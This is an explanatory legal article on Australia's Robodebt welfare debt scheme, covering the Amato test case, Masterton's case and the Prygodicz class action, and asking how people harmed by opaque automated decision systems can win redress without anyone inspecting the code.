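# Robodebt as a precedent for holding deployers of opaque automated systems liable without inspecting the model

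## What a court can examine when an automated decision causes harm

Governments and companies use automated systems to decide who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview and who owes money. The deployer is the body that uses such a system on people, whether or not it also built the system. A system is opaque if the people it affects cannot examine its internal workings (the code, the training data, the numerical weights a model has learned) or could not understand them if they did. Someone harmed by an opaque system may be unable to explain to a court how it reached its result, and the judge may be no better able to work it out. That person may still have grounds to sue. In Australia, welfare recipients challenged an automated debt scheme known as Robodebt and got money back without any court examining the software.

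Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through Centrelink, averaged a recipient's tax office income record over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income. Where the figures disagreed, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct them, and raised a debt if no adequate answer came. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Commonwealth (the federal government) unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in this way from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access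 to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a similar sum but a higher count, 526,000 people, citing the report of the public inquiry into the scheme.

### Five targets

A claimant, meaning the person who sues, has five things to aim at.

- The internals of the system. A man refused a loan alleges that a fault in the lender's code mixed up his record with someone else's.
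- The method or rule that the deployer applied. The Robodebt claimants said that averaging a year's income was no lawful way to work out what a person earned in a fortnight, however accurately the computer did the division.
- The evidence on which a decision rested. An agency that has to find what a woman earned in March has nothing on file but her total for the year.
- The pattern of results. Rejected job applicants count the outcomes and find that a screening tool turns away people over forty at twice the rate of younger ones.
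- The deployer's own conduct. A company switches on a system that it never tested, or promises customers that a person will review each case and then lets the software decide.

Only claims about the system's internals require anyone to inspect it. The other claims depend on material outside it: a statute, one person's file, a count of decisions, a contract, or the emails of the people in charge.

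A challenge to the method attacks the deployer's way of reaching decisions, whatever the software does inside. In Robodebt this was nearly the same complaint as the challenge to the evidence, because the fault in averaging was that its results did not show what the department had to find. But the two complaints can differ. The Federal Court's 2021 declarations cover debts for which the Commonwealth relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence, such as a sign that the person earned a steady wage, so they do not condemn averaging in every case. A lawful method can also produce a bad decision if it is applied to the wrong payslip.

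### Why the internals are the hardest to attack

One obstacle to inspecting the code is that deployers often buy their systems from vendors, who may regard the code as a trade secret and license it on terms that forbid disclosure. A judge can order inspection on confidential terms, but the claimant has to persuade the judge to do so before learning whether the code contains anything useful.

Inspecting a model is also expensive, because it takes time and experts, usually on both sides. An independent referee put the claimants' reasonable legal costs in *Prygodicz* at A$8.4 million, even though the case settled on the first day of trial and its disputes were over law. The two sides' outlines of argument ran to 148 and 96 pages, on matters such as whether the government owed the claimants a duty of care. The claimants' solicitors worked on a no-win no-fee basis and promised to cover the other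 side's costs if the claim failed. Justice Murphy, who heard the case, doubted that anyone could have brought it otherwise.

A machine learning model is hard to explain even when there is money and a court order to inspect it. A conventional program is a list of instructions, and a patient reader can find the line that divides a year's income by twenty-six. Training a model instead adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. No one writes down a rule, and no single weight corresponds to a reason, so a court could have every number in the model and still be unable to tell from them why it turned down one applicant. An expert can change one input at a time and record how the output changes. This may be excellent evidence of the pattern of results, but it does not show how the model produced them.

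Robodebt was among the easier systems in this range for a court to examine. Carney distinguishes automated decision-making, in which computation replaces a decision by officials, from artificial intelligence, which he defines, following a parliamentary committee, as a system that generates predictive outputs "without explicit programming". By those definitions, Robodebt was automated decision-making. Its rule fits in one sentence, and Justice Murphy described the whole scheme, from the benefit rules to the garnishing of tax refunds, in seven paragraphs without mentioning source code. The recipients could not see the code, but they had little need to once the rule was known. The litigation is therefore a fair test of whether claimants who know the deployer's rule can win without inspecting the system, but a much weaker test for cases where even the deployer could not state a rule.

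### Setting a decision aside and claiming money

In judicial review, a court asks whether a public body had legal power to decide as it did. If it had none, the court can quash the decision or declare it invalid, but it does not ordinarily award damages. A claim for money needs a separate legal ground. Australia also has tribunals that conduct merits review, in which they reconsider the whole matter and make the decision again. A win in a tribunal could correct one person's debt and leave the scheme running. By the end of May 2017, about 29 tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging, and the Commonwealth had neither appealed to a court nor stopped the practice.

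Judicial review is mainly a remedy against public bodies. A person with a grievance about a company's system has to bring a private claim, for example in contract, consumer protection or discrimination law.

A decision that an agency makes outside its powers is void from the start, so it never created the legal obligation that the agency announced. The Commonwealth argued that a right to repayment arose only once somebody set the debt aside, which would have reduced the interest it owed. Justice Murphy found it hard to see why the law should treat a debt that the government had no power to raise as regular until the government admitted it lacked that power. Invalidity removes the decision but leaves open whether the person had in fact received too much, a limit that comes up again in later litigation. The agency may decide again on proper evidence.

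Claimants in the Robodebt cases sought money on three grounds, which differ in how much a claimant must prove about the people responsible.

A claim in unjust enrichment requires the least proof. The claimants had to show that the Commonwealth had gained money, that the gain came at their expense, that keeping it would be unjust, and that no defence applied. They did not have to prove fault, so a department that acted in good faith on a calculation it had no power to rely on may still have to give the money back. But the claim covers only what the deployer received, so a person who got a frightening demand and paid nothing has no payment to recover.

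Negligence can cover other losses. The claimant must prove that the deployer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. A claim against a welfare agency may fail because the court finds no duty, even though negligence seems the natural claim against a deployer that failed to test its system. If no earlier case recognises a duty, an Australian court examines the features of the relationship between the parties before imposing one. Justice Murphy thought the Robodebt claimants were unlikely to establish a duty, partly because earlier judges had held that the system of reviews and tribunals in welfare law ruled out a damages claim over the same decisions.

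Misfeasance in public office requires the most proof. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach explained that the claimant must prove that a public officer acted invalidly while purporting to discharge public duties, and that the act caused damage. The officer must also have known that the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and must have intended harm, known it was likely, or been recklessly indifferent to the risk. The evidence is in minutes, emails and legal advice. Justice Beach remarked that the elements "are not easily made out", and the claim is available only against people who hold public office.

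### Suing as a group, and getting the documents

The Commonwealth collected A$751 million, or just under A$2,000 a person. Hardly anyone would pay for a lawsuit of this kind over that amount. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and in *Prygodicz* six named claimants represented about 648,000 people. The outcome binds all group members who have not opted out, including those who hoped for more, and any settlement needs a judge's approval. This procedure suits a challenge to the method because the deployer applied one rule to everybody. A ruling on that rule would answer the main question for the whole group, whereas a court would have to try complaints about wrong payslips one at a time.

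Claimants learn what the deployer knew and did through discovery, the compulsory exchange of relevant documents before trial. The Robodebt claimants built their case mainly on documents that the Commonwealth handed over, so Justice Murphy expected little dispute about the facts. But discovery can leave gaps, and in this case the parties disputed claims of legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, and public interest immunity, which protects some government material. Documents were still arriving as the trial date approached. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later made many thousands of documents public. According to Justice Beach, the claimants lacked many of them when they agreed to the settlement that the court approved in 2021.

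### What kind of precedent Robodebt is

The word "precedent" has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. In a common law system such as Australia's, courts must follow the legal rule on which a higher court decided an earlier case. According to the Law Project's Australian guide, *ratio decidendi and obiter dictum*, the rule must, among other things, have been a necessary step to the conclusion, and the parties must have argued the point in court. Justice Edelman of the High Court, the country's highest, took a somewhat broader view in a 2023 dissent excerpted in Hearsay's *To Neglect Legal Reasoning and Considered Dicta as Precedent is Wrong, Wrong*. He counted as precedent the results of cases, the reasoning necessary for them, and judges' seriously considered remarks on points they did not have to decide.

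*Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) is a precedent in the strict sense, because other Australian courts must now follow the High Court of Australia's interpretation of one line in a benefits formula. The two sides disagreed about how to count income under that line when nobody can establish the fortnight in which the person earned it. Five judges heard argument and gave a single set of reasons.

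No one argued the opposing case at a trial in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the test case of November 2019. The government agreed to declarations that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and the court made consent orders in terms the parties had settled. Such orders bind the parties. Mondaq's *think before you consent* reports a family law appeal in which the judges explained that a consent order draws its force from the court that made it, and that a party who regrets it cannot attack it on its merits. But the English Court of Appeal held in *Kadhim v Housing Benefit Board, London Borough of Brent* (2000), "not without some hesitation", that a later court is free to depart from a proposition of law that an earlier court assumed without argument. English rulings do not bind Australian judges, but the Australian guide's requirement of argument in court supports the same conclusion.

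iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm* blurred the distinction by calling the orders a judgment and announcing a "bad machine" precedent. Lawyers can make a similar mistake for decades. In *A Matter of Precedent*, Barr argues that Australian courts and scholars have long treated a 1979 High Court decision on First Nations sovereignty as settled authority, although the judges split evenly on a procedural application and said little about the substance.

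A judge who approves a class action settlement gives reasons, often long ones, for finding it a fair and reasonable compromise, both between the two sides and among the claimants, and within a range of reasonable outcomes. To do this, the judge has to estimate who would have won. Justice Murphy did so in 2021, rating the main unjust enrichment claims as good and the negligence claims as weak, but wrote that he did "not purport to decide any question or issue" about the strength of either side's case. His estimate is a well-informed forecast, and another judge may disagree with it. The Commonwealth had settled without admitting liability. In June 2026 Justice Beach set the approval aside, with both sides' consent, to make way for a larger settlement.

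Neither the consent orders nor the settlement approvals oblige a later court to hold a deployer liable. Robodebt is a precedent mainly in that it shows how to argue such a case. The claimants compared the rule the department used to turn data into debts with what the statute required the department to find, and asked for their money back. The Commonwealth conceded in its court filings that averaging alone could not establish a debt. A concession is weaker evidence than a ruling, because governments concede for many reasons. Justice Murphy wrote that he could not know why the Commonwealth had reversed its position and begun refunding the money, though he thought one could infer that the claimants' prospects, the pending mediation and the approaching hearing had played a part.

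## Amato v Commonwealth: why averaging income could not prove a debt

In June 2019, Deanna Amato brought the case in which the Commonwealth first conceded that averaging income could not establish a debt. Amato had received Austudy, a payment for full-time students aged 25 or over, while studying in 2012. Six years later, the Department of Human Services decided she had to repay all of it. Victoria Legal Aid ran her case. The two sides agreed on the facts before the hearing, so the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) gives an unusually exact account of how the department turned a tax record into a debt.

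### From a tax record to a seized refund

The statement covers the version of the scheme that the department ran from February 2017. A successor programme took over new reviews in late 2018 and also used averaged tax data.

The process began with the pay that employers had reported to the tax office for each worker over the financial year (July to June in Australia). The department added up the pay from every employer the person had worked for while on a benefit, then multiplied the total by the share of the year spent on the benefit, so three months on a benefit meant a quarter of the total. If the result differed from what the person had reported to Centrelink, the department sent a registered letter to the last address on file. The letter listed the employment dates and earnings from the tax office and warned that the department might apply them to the person's record.

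The person then had 28 days to respond. If Australia Post had reported the letter delivered and the person did not respond, the department assigned a compliance officer. The officer's instructions, set out in a policy document called the Operational Blueprint, were roughly as follows.

1. Spread the income in the tax data evenly over the fortnights of the job, treat the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight, and recalculate the benefit.
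2. If this produces a debt of more than A$50, search the person's file for an explanation, such as payslips that someone has already checked.
3. If the file does not fully explain the gap, choose "suitable information" about the person's income and enter it in a calculation tool.
4. Make two "genuine attempts" to reach the person by telephone.
5. If the calls fail, or the person offers nothing that explains the gap, treat the calculation as accurate enough to support a debt. Add a penalty if the person has not provided information about their income.

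The department then posted a debt notice, with payment due in 28 days. If a former recipient owed A$20 or more and had no payment plan, it sent a warning and passed the person's details to the tax office. Computers did the rest. When the person's next tax return produced a refund, the tax office's system alerted the department's, which replied with the amount of the debt, and the tax office diverted the money. (The court papers call the spreading of income "apportioning", but it is not the older Centrelink method of that name at issue in *Chaplin*.)

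The outcome depended mostly on what counted as "suitable information". Averaged tax data could qualify, but the income the person had reported at the time could not unless the officer could verify it during one of the telephone calls. If nobody answered, an officer with both sets of figures on the screen had to use the averages.

The parties agreed that the steps before the compliance officer took over were "partly automated", which is less than the scheme's nickname suggests. In the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, Justice Murphy described the Robodebt system as making the assumption about fortnightly income and sending the debt letter. That may be accurate for the scheme as a whole, but in Amato's case the officer applied the figures. The officer's involvement did not protect Amato, because the instructions left so little to judge. It does show that the legal fault lay in the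 instruction, which would have produced the same unlawful debts if clerks had applied it by hand.

When people did not answer, Robodebt averaged their income instead of getting pay details from their employers. Staff had compared tax and benefit records for years before that. According to the royal commission's report, as reproduced by barnoldlaw (2023), they used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. If the recipient could not clear up the difference, staff required the employer to supply detailed pay information. *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, by two of Amato's lawyers (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020), puts potential debts under the new system at 20,000 a week. Contacting an employer about each one would have been a great deal of work, while averaging needed no information from anyone outside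 the tax and benefit agencies.

### Six fortnights in 2012

Amato worked for one café throughout the 2011–12 financial year, and the tax office recorded A$24,811 in pay. She worked full time until she began her studies in February 2012, and casually after that. She received Austudy for the six fortnights from 4 April to 26 June.

The department divided A$24,811 by the 366 days of the year, which gives A$67.79 a day. Fourteen days at the unrounded rate come to A$949.05. The officer replaced the income Amato reported for each fortnight with that amount. Her lawyers say this overestimated her income almost fourfold, which implies she earned about A$250 a fortnight. Over the six fortnights, averaging attributed about A$5,694 to her, but the lawyers' figure implies she earned roughly A$1,500. The difference was pay from earlier months, before she received any Austudy.

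The department made three assessments of the same period.

| Date | Alleged overpayment | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2018 | A$2,924.28 | A$291.10 | A$3,215.38 |
| 6 March 2019 | A$2,504.42 | A$250.40 | A$2,754.82 |
| 21 August 2019 | A$1.48 | none | waived |

The first figure would have been wrong even if the averaging had been valid. The department had paid Amato A$2,882.20 in Austudy for the whole period, so even before the penalty it was asking for A$42 more than it had paid her. The officer had counted a seventh fortnight, in late March, for which she had received nothing. A quality check in February 2019 corrected that mistake but did not change the averaging. On the corrected figures, the department's position was that Amato had been entitled to about A$63 a fortnight, when it had paid her about A$480.

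For most of this time she knew nothing about it. The department was writing to an address she had left in 2014, which she had no duty to update because she was no longer receiving payments. One registered letter came back marked "return to sender" in October 2017, but the department kept sending letters there. At 8.21 on the morning of 27 February 2018 an officer ran the averaged figures, and about three minutes later left Amato a voicemail. An officer left a second message at 10.49 the next morning and noted that, because she had not answered either call, "match data will be applied". At 11.42 the department decided to use the averaged data. In September it took her entire tax refund, A$1,709.87. Amato found out from her accountant the following January.

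She sued on 6 June 2019. On 9 July the department wrote to the café and her bank for records, using a power it had held all along. The café's information arrived within a week and the bank's within two. Working from real figures, the department found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$3.81 in another. It had also failed to pay her A$482.83 for the fortnight in March. It waived the A$1.48 and a week later returned A$1,769.87, which was the refund plus A$60 she had paid under an instalment plan. In its letter, the department told her about the A$1.48 but not that it had underpaid her by about A$485 overall.

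### Why a yearly figure was not evidence

Getting one student's income wrong is a mistake of fact that a tribunal can correct, and is not in itself unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) therefore challenged the basis on which any officer following the Blueprint could find a debt. Most of its arguments would have held even if Amato had owed some money.

Under the Social Security Act, an overpayment is a debt to the Commonwealth "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one, and the relevant provision covered people who were "not entitled" to the benefit they had obtained. Entitlement to Austudy was assessed fortnight by fortnight. The Act set a maximum rate and reduced it according to the income the student earned, derived or received in that fortnight. Apart from special rules for items such as leave payments, the formula did not allow income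 to be spread over a longer period. To find that Amato owed money for the fortnight beginning 4 April, an official had to find out, or reasonably infer, what she earned in that fortnight.

The Act did not expressly require an official to decide that a debt existed before demanding payment. That left room to argue that a debt's existence did not depend on anyone's decision, which would make the officers' reasoning irrelevant. Amato's barristers relied on a line of cases beginning with *Director-General of Social Services v Hangan* (1982), where the court held that officials had to decide that money was owed before trying to recover it. The Commonwealth contended that its letters were valid statutory notices even if an officer had miscalculated the amount. Amato's barristers contrasted tax law, under which Parliament has made a notice of assessment conclusive evidence of the amount in most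 proceedings. Social security law has no equivalent, so they argued that a debt notice was no evidence that the debt existed.

Evidence is probative if it can support the fact that a decision-maker has to find. Amato's barristers said that a yearly total was not probative of her income in any one fortnight, because it concerned a different period and the officers had nothing to show that her pay was steady. The officers knew that she was a full-time student who had received a benefit for only part of the year, which made it unlikely that she had earned the same amount in all 26 fortnights. The tax office also recorded what the café had paid by 30 June, whereas Austudy depended on what Amato had earned. If she worked a shift in June and was paid for it in July, the tax office would count that pay in the following financial year.

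A yearly income total has some value as evidence. Suppose a man received a benefit all year and reported A$10,000 in earnings, but his employer paid him A$15,000. Leaving aside differences of timing, he must have under-reported at some point, and the tax figure is a good reason to investigate. But it does not show which fortnights he misreported, so it cannot be used to calculate the benefit payable in each fortnight or the size of the debt. For someone who received a benefit for only twelve weeks, the total is weak grounds even for suspicion, because she may have earned the extra money before she applied.

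The Commonwealth answered that the officers could infer from Amato's silence that she did not dispute the averaged figures. Her barristers replied that she had not disputed them because she had never heard of them, and that the returned letter should have alerted the department to this. They also said the inference reversed the burden of proof. The Act required an official to establish a debt before demanding payment, but the department assumed the debt and left the person to disprove it, often with payslips several years old. Another provision let the department require a former recipient to explain a matter only if it had arisen within the previous 13 weeks, but the first letter to Amato concerned income from more than five years earlier.

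The department did not need to guess, because the power it used in July 2019 allowed it to require information from anyone who might have it, including an employer. The barristers argued that Parliament would hardly have provided a way to get reliable figures if officials were free to rely on speculation instead. They also argued that a general power to average would have made the Act's specific provisions for spreading out income unnecessary. One of those provisions spread certain amounts over 52 weeks but expressly excluded ordinary wages.

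The penalty and the seizure of the refund each had separate legal conditions. The Act allowed a penalty if the debt arose because someone had failed to give information that the law required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. The Blueprint told officers to add a penalty when a person had not supplied information about their employment income, although no law obliged anyone to answer the department's letter. In court the Commonwealth relied instead on the condition about false information, a serious allegation that was hard to reconcile with an overpayment of A$1.48. The department could take the refund only after seeking a payment arrangement and only if Amato had "failed" to enter a reasonable one, but she could hardly have entered an arrangement for a debt she did not know about.

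### The orders of 27 November 2019

Victoria Legal Aid filed these arguments on 11 November 2019. An internal Centrelink email of 19 November, reported by Carney (2019), announced the end of debts based on averaging alone. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government wrote to the court on 25 November conceding that the debt, the penalty and the seizure were unlawful. Justice Davies made the orders by consent two days later. The hearing had been due on 2 December, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* lists a message headed "matter decided - no appearance required on 2 December".

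The court declared that the Commonwealth had not validly demanded the money, because the decision-maker could not have been satisfied, on the information they had, that Amato owed the amount alleged. The Commonwealth also had to pay her legal costs and A$92.06 in interest.

According to the statement of reasons that came with the orders, the officer had assumed that Amato earned her year's income in equal fortnightly amounts. A passage quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* says that no probative material supported this assumption, "in the ATO Information or otherwise" (the ATO is the tax office). The income she had reported for each fortnight was probative material that contradicted it. A news report held by the AI Incident Database quotes the conclusion that the finding of an overpayment was "not open on the material before the decision-maker".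 The finding was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", which means that no logical ground connected it to the evidence. The phrase does not imply anything about the officer's motives.

Browne and Brumby-Rendell explain that the two sides supplied the content of the reasons in a joint letter, although the Canberra Times attributed the reasons to Justice Davies. The reasons are good evidence of what the Commonwealth was prepared to accept. According to the lawyers' summary, the reasons on the debt concern only what was in the officer's file and do not address the wider arguments about the burden of proof or the unused powers. Like the 2021 declarations, they would not help a person whose file showed a steady wage, and they do not settle whether someone with an invalid debt had been overpaid.

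### Madeleine Masterton's case

Amato's was Victoria Legal Aid's second test case, after Madeleine Masterton's. In June 2018 Centrelink had raised a debt of A$3,725.04 against Masterton, plus a 10 per cent penalty, for a period when she was studying and working part time. She applied to the Federal Court in February 2019, and within a week Centrelink cut the debt to A$602.87. At the first case management hearing the Commonwealth asked for time to recalculate again. This time it dropped the averaging, accepted the income Masterton had originally declared, and found that she owed nothing. It then argued that without a debt there was no longer a justiciable matter, meaning a live dispute that a court could resolve.

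Any deployer that can reverse its decisions one at a time can try to avoid a ruling on its method this way. A lender can approve the one applicant who sues and keep rejecting others by the same rule. Cancelling Masterton's A$3,725 debt cost the department almost nothing compared with a ruling on a method it was applying to hundreds of thousands of people. A claimant cannot easily object, because she went to court to say that she owed nothing and the agency now agrees. Courts sensibly decline to answer hypothetical questions, but this one was hypothetical only for Masterton, since the department was still averaging other people's incomes. By the lawyers' figures, only 1.1 per cent of debts ever received a formal internal review.

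The royal commission later found that some actions of Renée Leon, the former departmental secretary, in relation to the litigation were "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of the scheme", as reported in InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023).

The department did much the same with Amato, recalculating her debt after she sued and then waiving what was left. But it had already taken her refund and kept it for almost a year before paying it back. Her barristers cited earlier cases in which courts held that a claimant can still recover interest on money repaid after the lawsuit began. The interest turned out to be A$92.06, but to decide whether she was owed it, a judge would first have to decide whether the department had been entitled to take the money. That gave the court a reason to examine the whole method.

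No judge decided whether withdrawing the debt had ended Masterton's case. A judge might have let it continue, given how many other people faced the same calculation. The court deferred the case until Amato's was over. Masterton's case was then discontinued, and the Commonwealth paid her costs. The tactic also helped Amato, because the department had to obtain her real pay records to recalculate her debt, and these gave her the best available evidence of how badly averaging had misstated her income. That evidence was in the agreed facts, but the Commonwealth avoided a contested ruling by conceding a week before the hearing.

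### How opaque was it?

Nobody examined any code in *Amato*, and the written argument did not depend on any. But the statement of facts, which both sides had agreed not to dispute, had two documents attached that described how the system worked. One was a protocol for the data-matching programme, and the other was a "Detailed Requirements Document", which specified what the software had to do. The agreed material also included the officers' instructions, screenshots of Amato's file, and a schedule of her reported and averaged income for each fortnight. The court therefore had as much detail about how the system worked as the dispute required, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce the A$949.05.

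If the Commonwealth had refused to explain its method, Amato's lawyers could probably still have worked out the arithmetic in her case, because a column showing a student earning the same income every fortnight is a clear sign of averaging. Without the Blueprint, it would have been harder to prove that the department had instructed its staff to treat everyone this way.

The people who received the letters were in a different position. The sentence the parties quoted from the first letter mentions applying tax office income to the person's record, but not dividing it evenly. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* is by someone who wrote about averaging in 2017 and recalls thinking then that Centrelink could not possibly have done it. Even after the orders, Victoria Legal Aid had to tell people who were unsure whether their debts came from averaging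 to phone Centrelink and ask for the details in writing. Amato received a schedule showing the calculation in March 2019, after she had asked about the debt, but the figures alone did not show that the department had no power to use them this way. In April she agreed to pay by instalments.

To address this kind of secrecy, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments that automate decisions explain the process in plain language on their websites and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems, including their technical aspects.

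Robodebt was opaque because the department had not properly explained it to the people it affected. The rule itself was not hard to understand, and once the department disclosed it, its fault was plain from the input it used, since a person's total income for a year cannot establish what they earned in a particular fortnight.

A department could instead give its officers a trained model's estimate of how likely it is that a person under-reported their income. If most of the model's past warnings had proved correct, the department could fairly argue that the score was probative material. Amato's lawyers could not have answered that argument by objecting that a yearly total does not show what a person earned in each fortnight. They would have needed the department's data to test how often the model was right, and for which kinds of people. Even without that data, they could still have argued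 that the Act requires a finding about what this person earned in this fortnight, and that a probability of under-reporting does not supply the amount.

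## Prygodicz v Commonwealth, 2019 to 2021: recovering the money

The *Amato* orders settled one woman's dispute and brought her A$92.06 in interest. They gave no right to a refund to the several hundred thousand other people from whom the department had taken money after calculating their debts in the same way. The law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action for those people eight days earlier, on 19 November 2019. That same day, an internal Centrelink email announced the end of debts based on averaging alone. Katherine Prygodicz, the first of the six named claimants, had discovered her debt when the tax office diverted her tax refund. The claimants sought repayment with interest, and damages for negligence.

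### From filing to the first day of trial

The claimants never had to prove at a trial that averaging was unlawful. The Commonwealth did not contest the point in its first defence, in February 2020. In July it expressly admitted that it could not establish a debt that depended even partly on averaging, unless it had other information suggesting that the person's fortnightly income was steady. But according to the Federal Court of Australia's 2021 judgment, it still denied that it was legally obliged to repay anyone.

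The Commonwealth repaid most of the money anyway. On 29 May 2020, six days before the two sides began mediation, the minister responsible, Stuart Robert, announced that it would refund whatever people had paid towards debts it had raised wholly or partly by averaging. A month later it promised to cancel the averaged debts on which it had collected nothing. By the time the case settled, it had returned about A$707.9 million of the A$751 million.

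The refunds left the claimants suing mainly for interest. The department had responded to Masterton and Amato in a similar way, dropping each woman's debt before a judge could rule on it. This was harder to do for a whole class, because refunding hundreds of thousands of people took months, and the Commonwealth still owed about A$43 million when the case settled. Interest, a trivial sum for Amato, could exceed A$100 million across the group.

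In September 2020, on the claimants' second attempt, Justice Murphy allowed them to allege that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Proof of that might have supported exemplary damages, which punish the defendant. Justice Lee refused the Commonwealth permission to appeal but questioned whether the claimants' lawyers had a reasonable basis for some of the allegations. Justice Murphy later doubted that the documents then available proved actual knowledge, a question the 2026 settlement reopened.

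The court had set aside two weeks for a trial starting on 16 November 2020. By then the claimants had received a large volume of the Commonwealth's documents, and both sides had filed long written arguments. The parties settled on the first day. The Commonwealth agreed to pay A$112 million, including the claimants' legal costs, on top of the refunds. It also agreed to consent to a declaration about averaged debts, but did not admit liability. Justice Murphy approved the settlement on 11 June 2021.

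No court decided whether the Commonwealth was liable in unjust enrichment or negligence. Case notes can obscure this. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the judge "found" the negligence claim weak, but he was only predicting the result of a trial, with the help of both sides' written arguments and a confidential opinion from the claimants' own barristers. He had also heard from a contradictor, a barrister whom the court appointed to speak for group members' interests.

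### What the court declared

The court did make a declaration, in terms the parties had agreed. It covered decisions that a person owed a debt because they had obtained a benefit they were not entitled to. Such a decision "was not validly made" if all of the following were true.

1. The rate of the person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight.
2. The Commonwealth assumed that the person had earned more in a particular fortnight than they had reported.
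3. It relied for that assumption solely on the tax office's record of the person's wages. It had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight, and nothing else to support the assumption.
4. It reached the assumed figure by averaging the tax data over a longer period, as if the income had been constant.

The declaration does not mention software, letters or automation. In July 2020 the claimants had asked for more, including a declaration that the Commonwealth acted unlawfully in using "calculations or other outputs of the Robodebt system" to get income details from people. A court would have had to examine what the system did at each stage and how people responded to decide that claim, but it can apply the agreed declaration using only the rule and the person's file.

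The contradictor thought the declaration was worth little, because the Commonwealth had already promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. Justice Murphy disagreed, calling the refund programme "a political promise", which a government could change or withdraw. The programme would also end one day, perhaps before someone who had been living overseas heard of it. That person could still rely on the declaration in court.

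### What the claimants had to show

To recover money for unjust enrichment in Australia, a claimant has to bring the case within an established category, such as payment by mistake or under duress. Hearsay's *An analysis of the High Court decision in Redland City Council v Kozik* warns that a judge may strike out a claim that alleges only unjust enrichment. Justice Murphy treated the Robodebt claim as one for "money had and received", the traditional name for an action to recover money that the defendant ought to give back, and used the elements of unjust enrichment to organise it.

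The Commonwealth conceded that it had been enriched wherever it collected money on an averaged debt, and that this was at the claimants' expense. A bank statement or a diverted tax refund is enough to prove both elements. Claimants recover the amount the defendant received, so nobody has to trace how a system error caused a particular loss.

The parties disputed the third element, the "unjust factor", which is the legal reason for reversing a payment. The claimants put forward five: that the Commonwealth had no lawful basis for taking the money, that people had paid by mistake, that the basis for the payments had failed, that officials had applied illegitimate pressure, and that the Commonwealth had breached a duty of care. Justice Murphy thought they had good prospects on the first, and on the second as an alternative.

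For the first, they relied on an English case, *Woolwich Equitable Building Society v Inland Revenue Commissioners*. The building society paid tax under a demand it was convinced was unlawful, then sued. The House of Lords, then the highest English court, held that a citizen who pays a tax or levy on an official demand made without legal power is, on the face of it, entitled to the money back. The citizen need not show a mistake or a threat. Lord Goff reasoned that otherwise the tax authority would get a large interest-free loan as a result of its own unlawful act. His reasoning suited the Robodebt claim because interest was most of what remained in dispute.

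Australia's High Court had never ruled on whether to adopt the *Woolwich* principle. Justice Murphy thought a court probably would adopt it, and that it would make no difference that Robodebt concerned welfare debts rather than taxes. He also saw little force in the Commonwealth's argument that Parliament meant a debt notice to have legal effect even if the department had no power to issue it.

The first of those predictions remains untested. In *Redland City Council v Kozik* (2024), the High Court heard a claim against a Queensland council that had charged waterside landowners for dredging and maintenance. The council had the power to impose such charges, but its resolutions were invalid because they omitted the estimated cost and duration of the work. It refunded what it had not yet spent and kept the rest. The court held, by three votes to two, that the landowners could recover the rest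 too, because they had paid in the mistaken belief that the law required them to. The majority therefore did not need to decide on *Woolwich*, and said that "large questions" would have to be faced first.

*Unjust enrichment in Australia* (2024), a survey of recent cases, lists *Prygodicz* among the decisions in which lower courts had been open to the principle. In the next survey of the same name, which covers the two years to September 2025, Barker and Kretowicz expect that the High Court will not have to decide for some time. They think mistake and failure of basis already cover almost every case in which someone needs to recover an unlawful tax.

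For most Robodebt recipients, the two grounds would probably lead to the same result. Someone who believed the letter and paid was mistaken about the law. Mistake less clearly covers someone who was sure the debt was wrong but paid to stop the debt collectors calling, because Australian law can refuse recovery to a person who chose to pay whether or not they owed the money. That person would probably have to argue that they paid under pressure. Mistake also doesn't obviously fit Amato, who made no payment herself because the tax office diverted her refund. *Woolwich* would deal with these cases more simply, if it applies to welfare debts, because it depends on the official's lack of power and not on the payer's state of mind.

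*Woolwich* applies only to public authorities, but anyone can be sued for money paid to them by mistake. If a company's billing system charges customers more than their contracts allow, the customers may be able to recover the excess by comparing the bills with the contracts. Their position is weaker if they got what they paid for. In a Victorian case discussed in *Kozik*, a tenant had paid almost three years' rent that was not legally due because the landlord had failed to supply a disclosure statement. The court let the landlord keep the rent because the tenant had occupied the premises.

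### The "juristic reason" defence

The Commonwealth said that some of the claimants had received benefits to which they were not entitled. It called this a "juristic reason" for keeping their money, and ran the defence against four of the six named claimants and an unspecified number of other people. Suppose the department averages a man's income and demands A$3,000, which he pays, but his payslips would have shown an overpayment of only A$1,000. The Commonwealth argued that the Social Security Act had made the A$1,000 a debt all along, however badly the department calculated it, so keeping that much was not unjust. It also argued that the claimants had to disprove such debts. The claimants replied that Australian law recognised no "juristic reason" defence.

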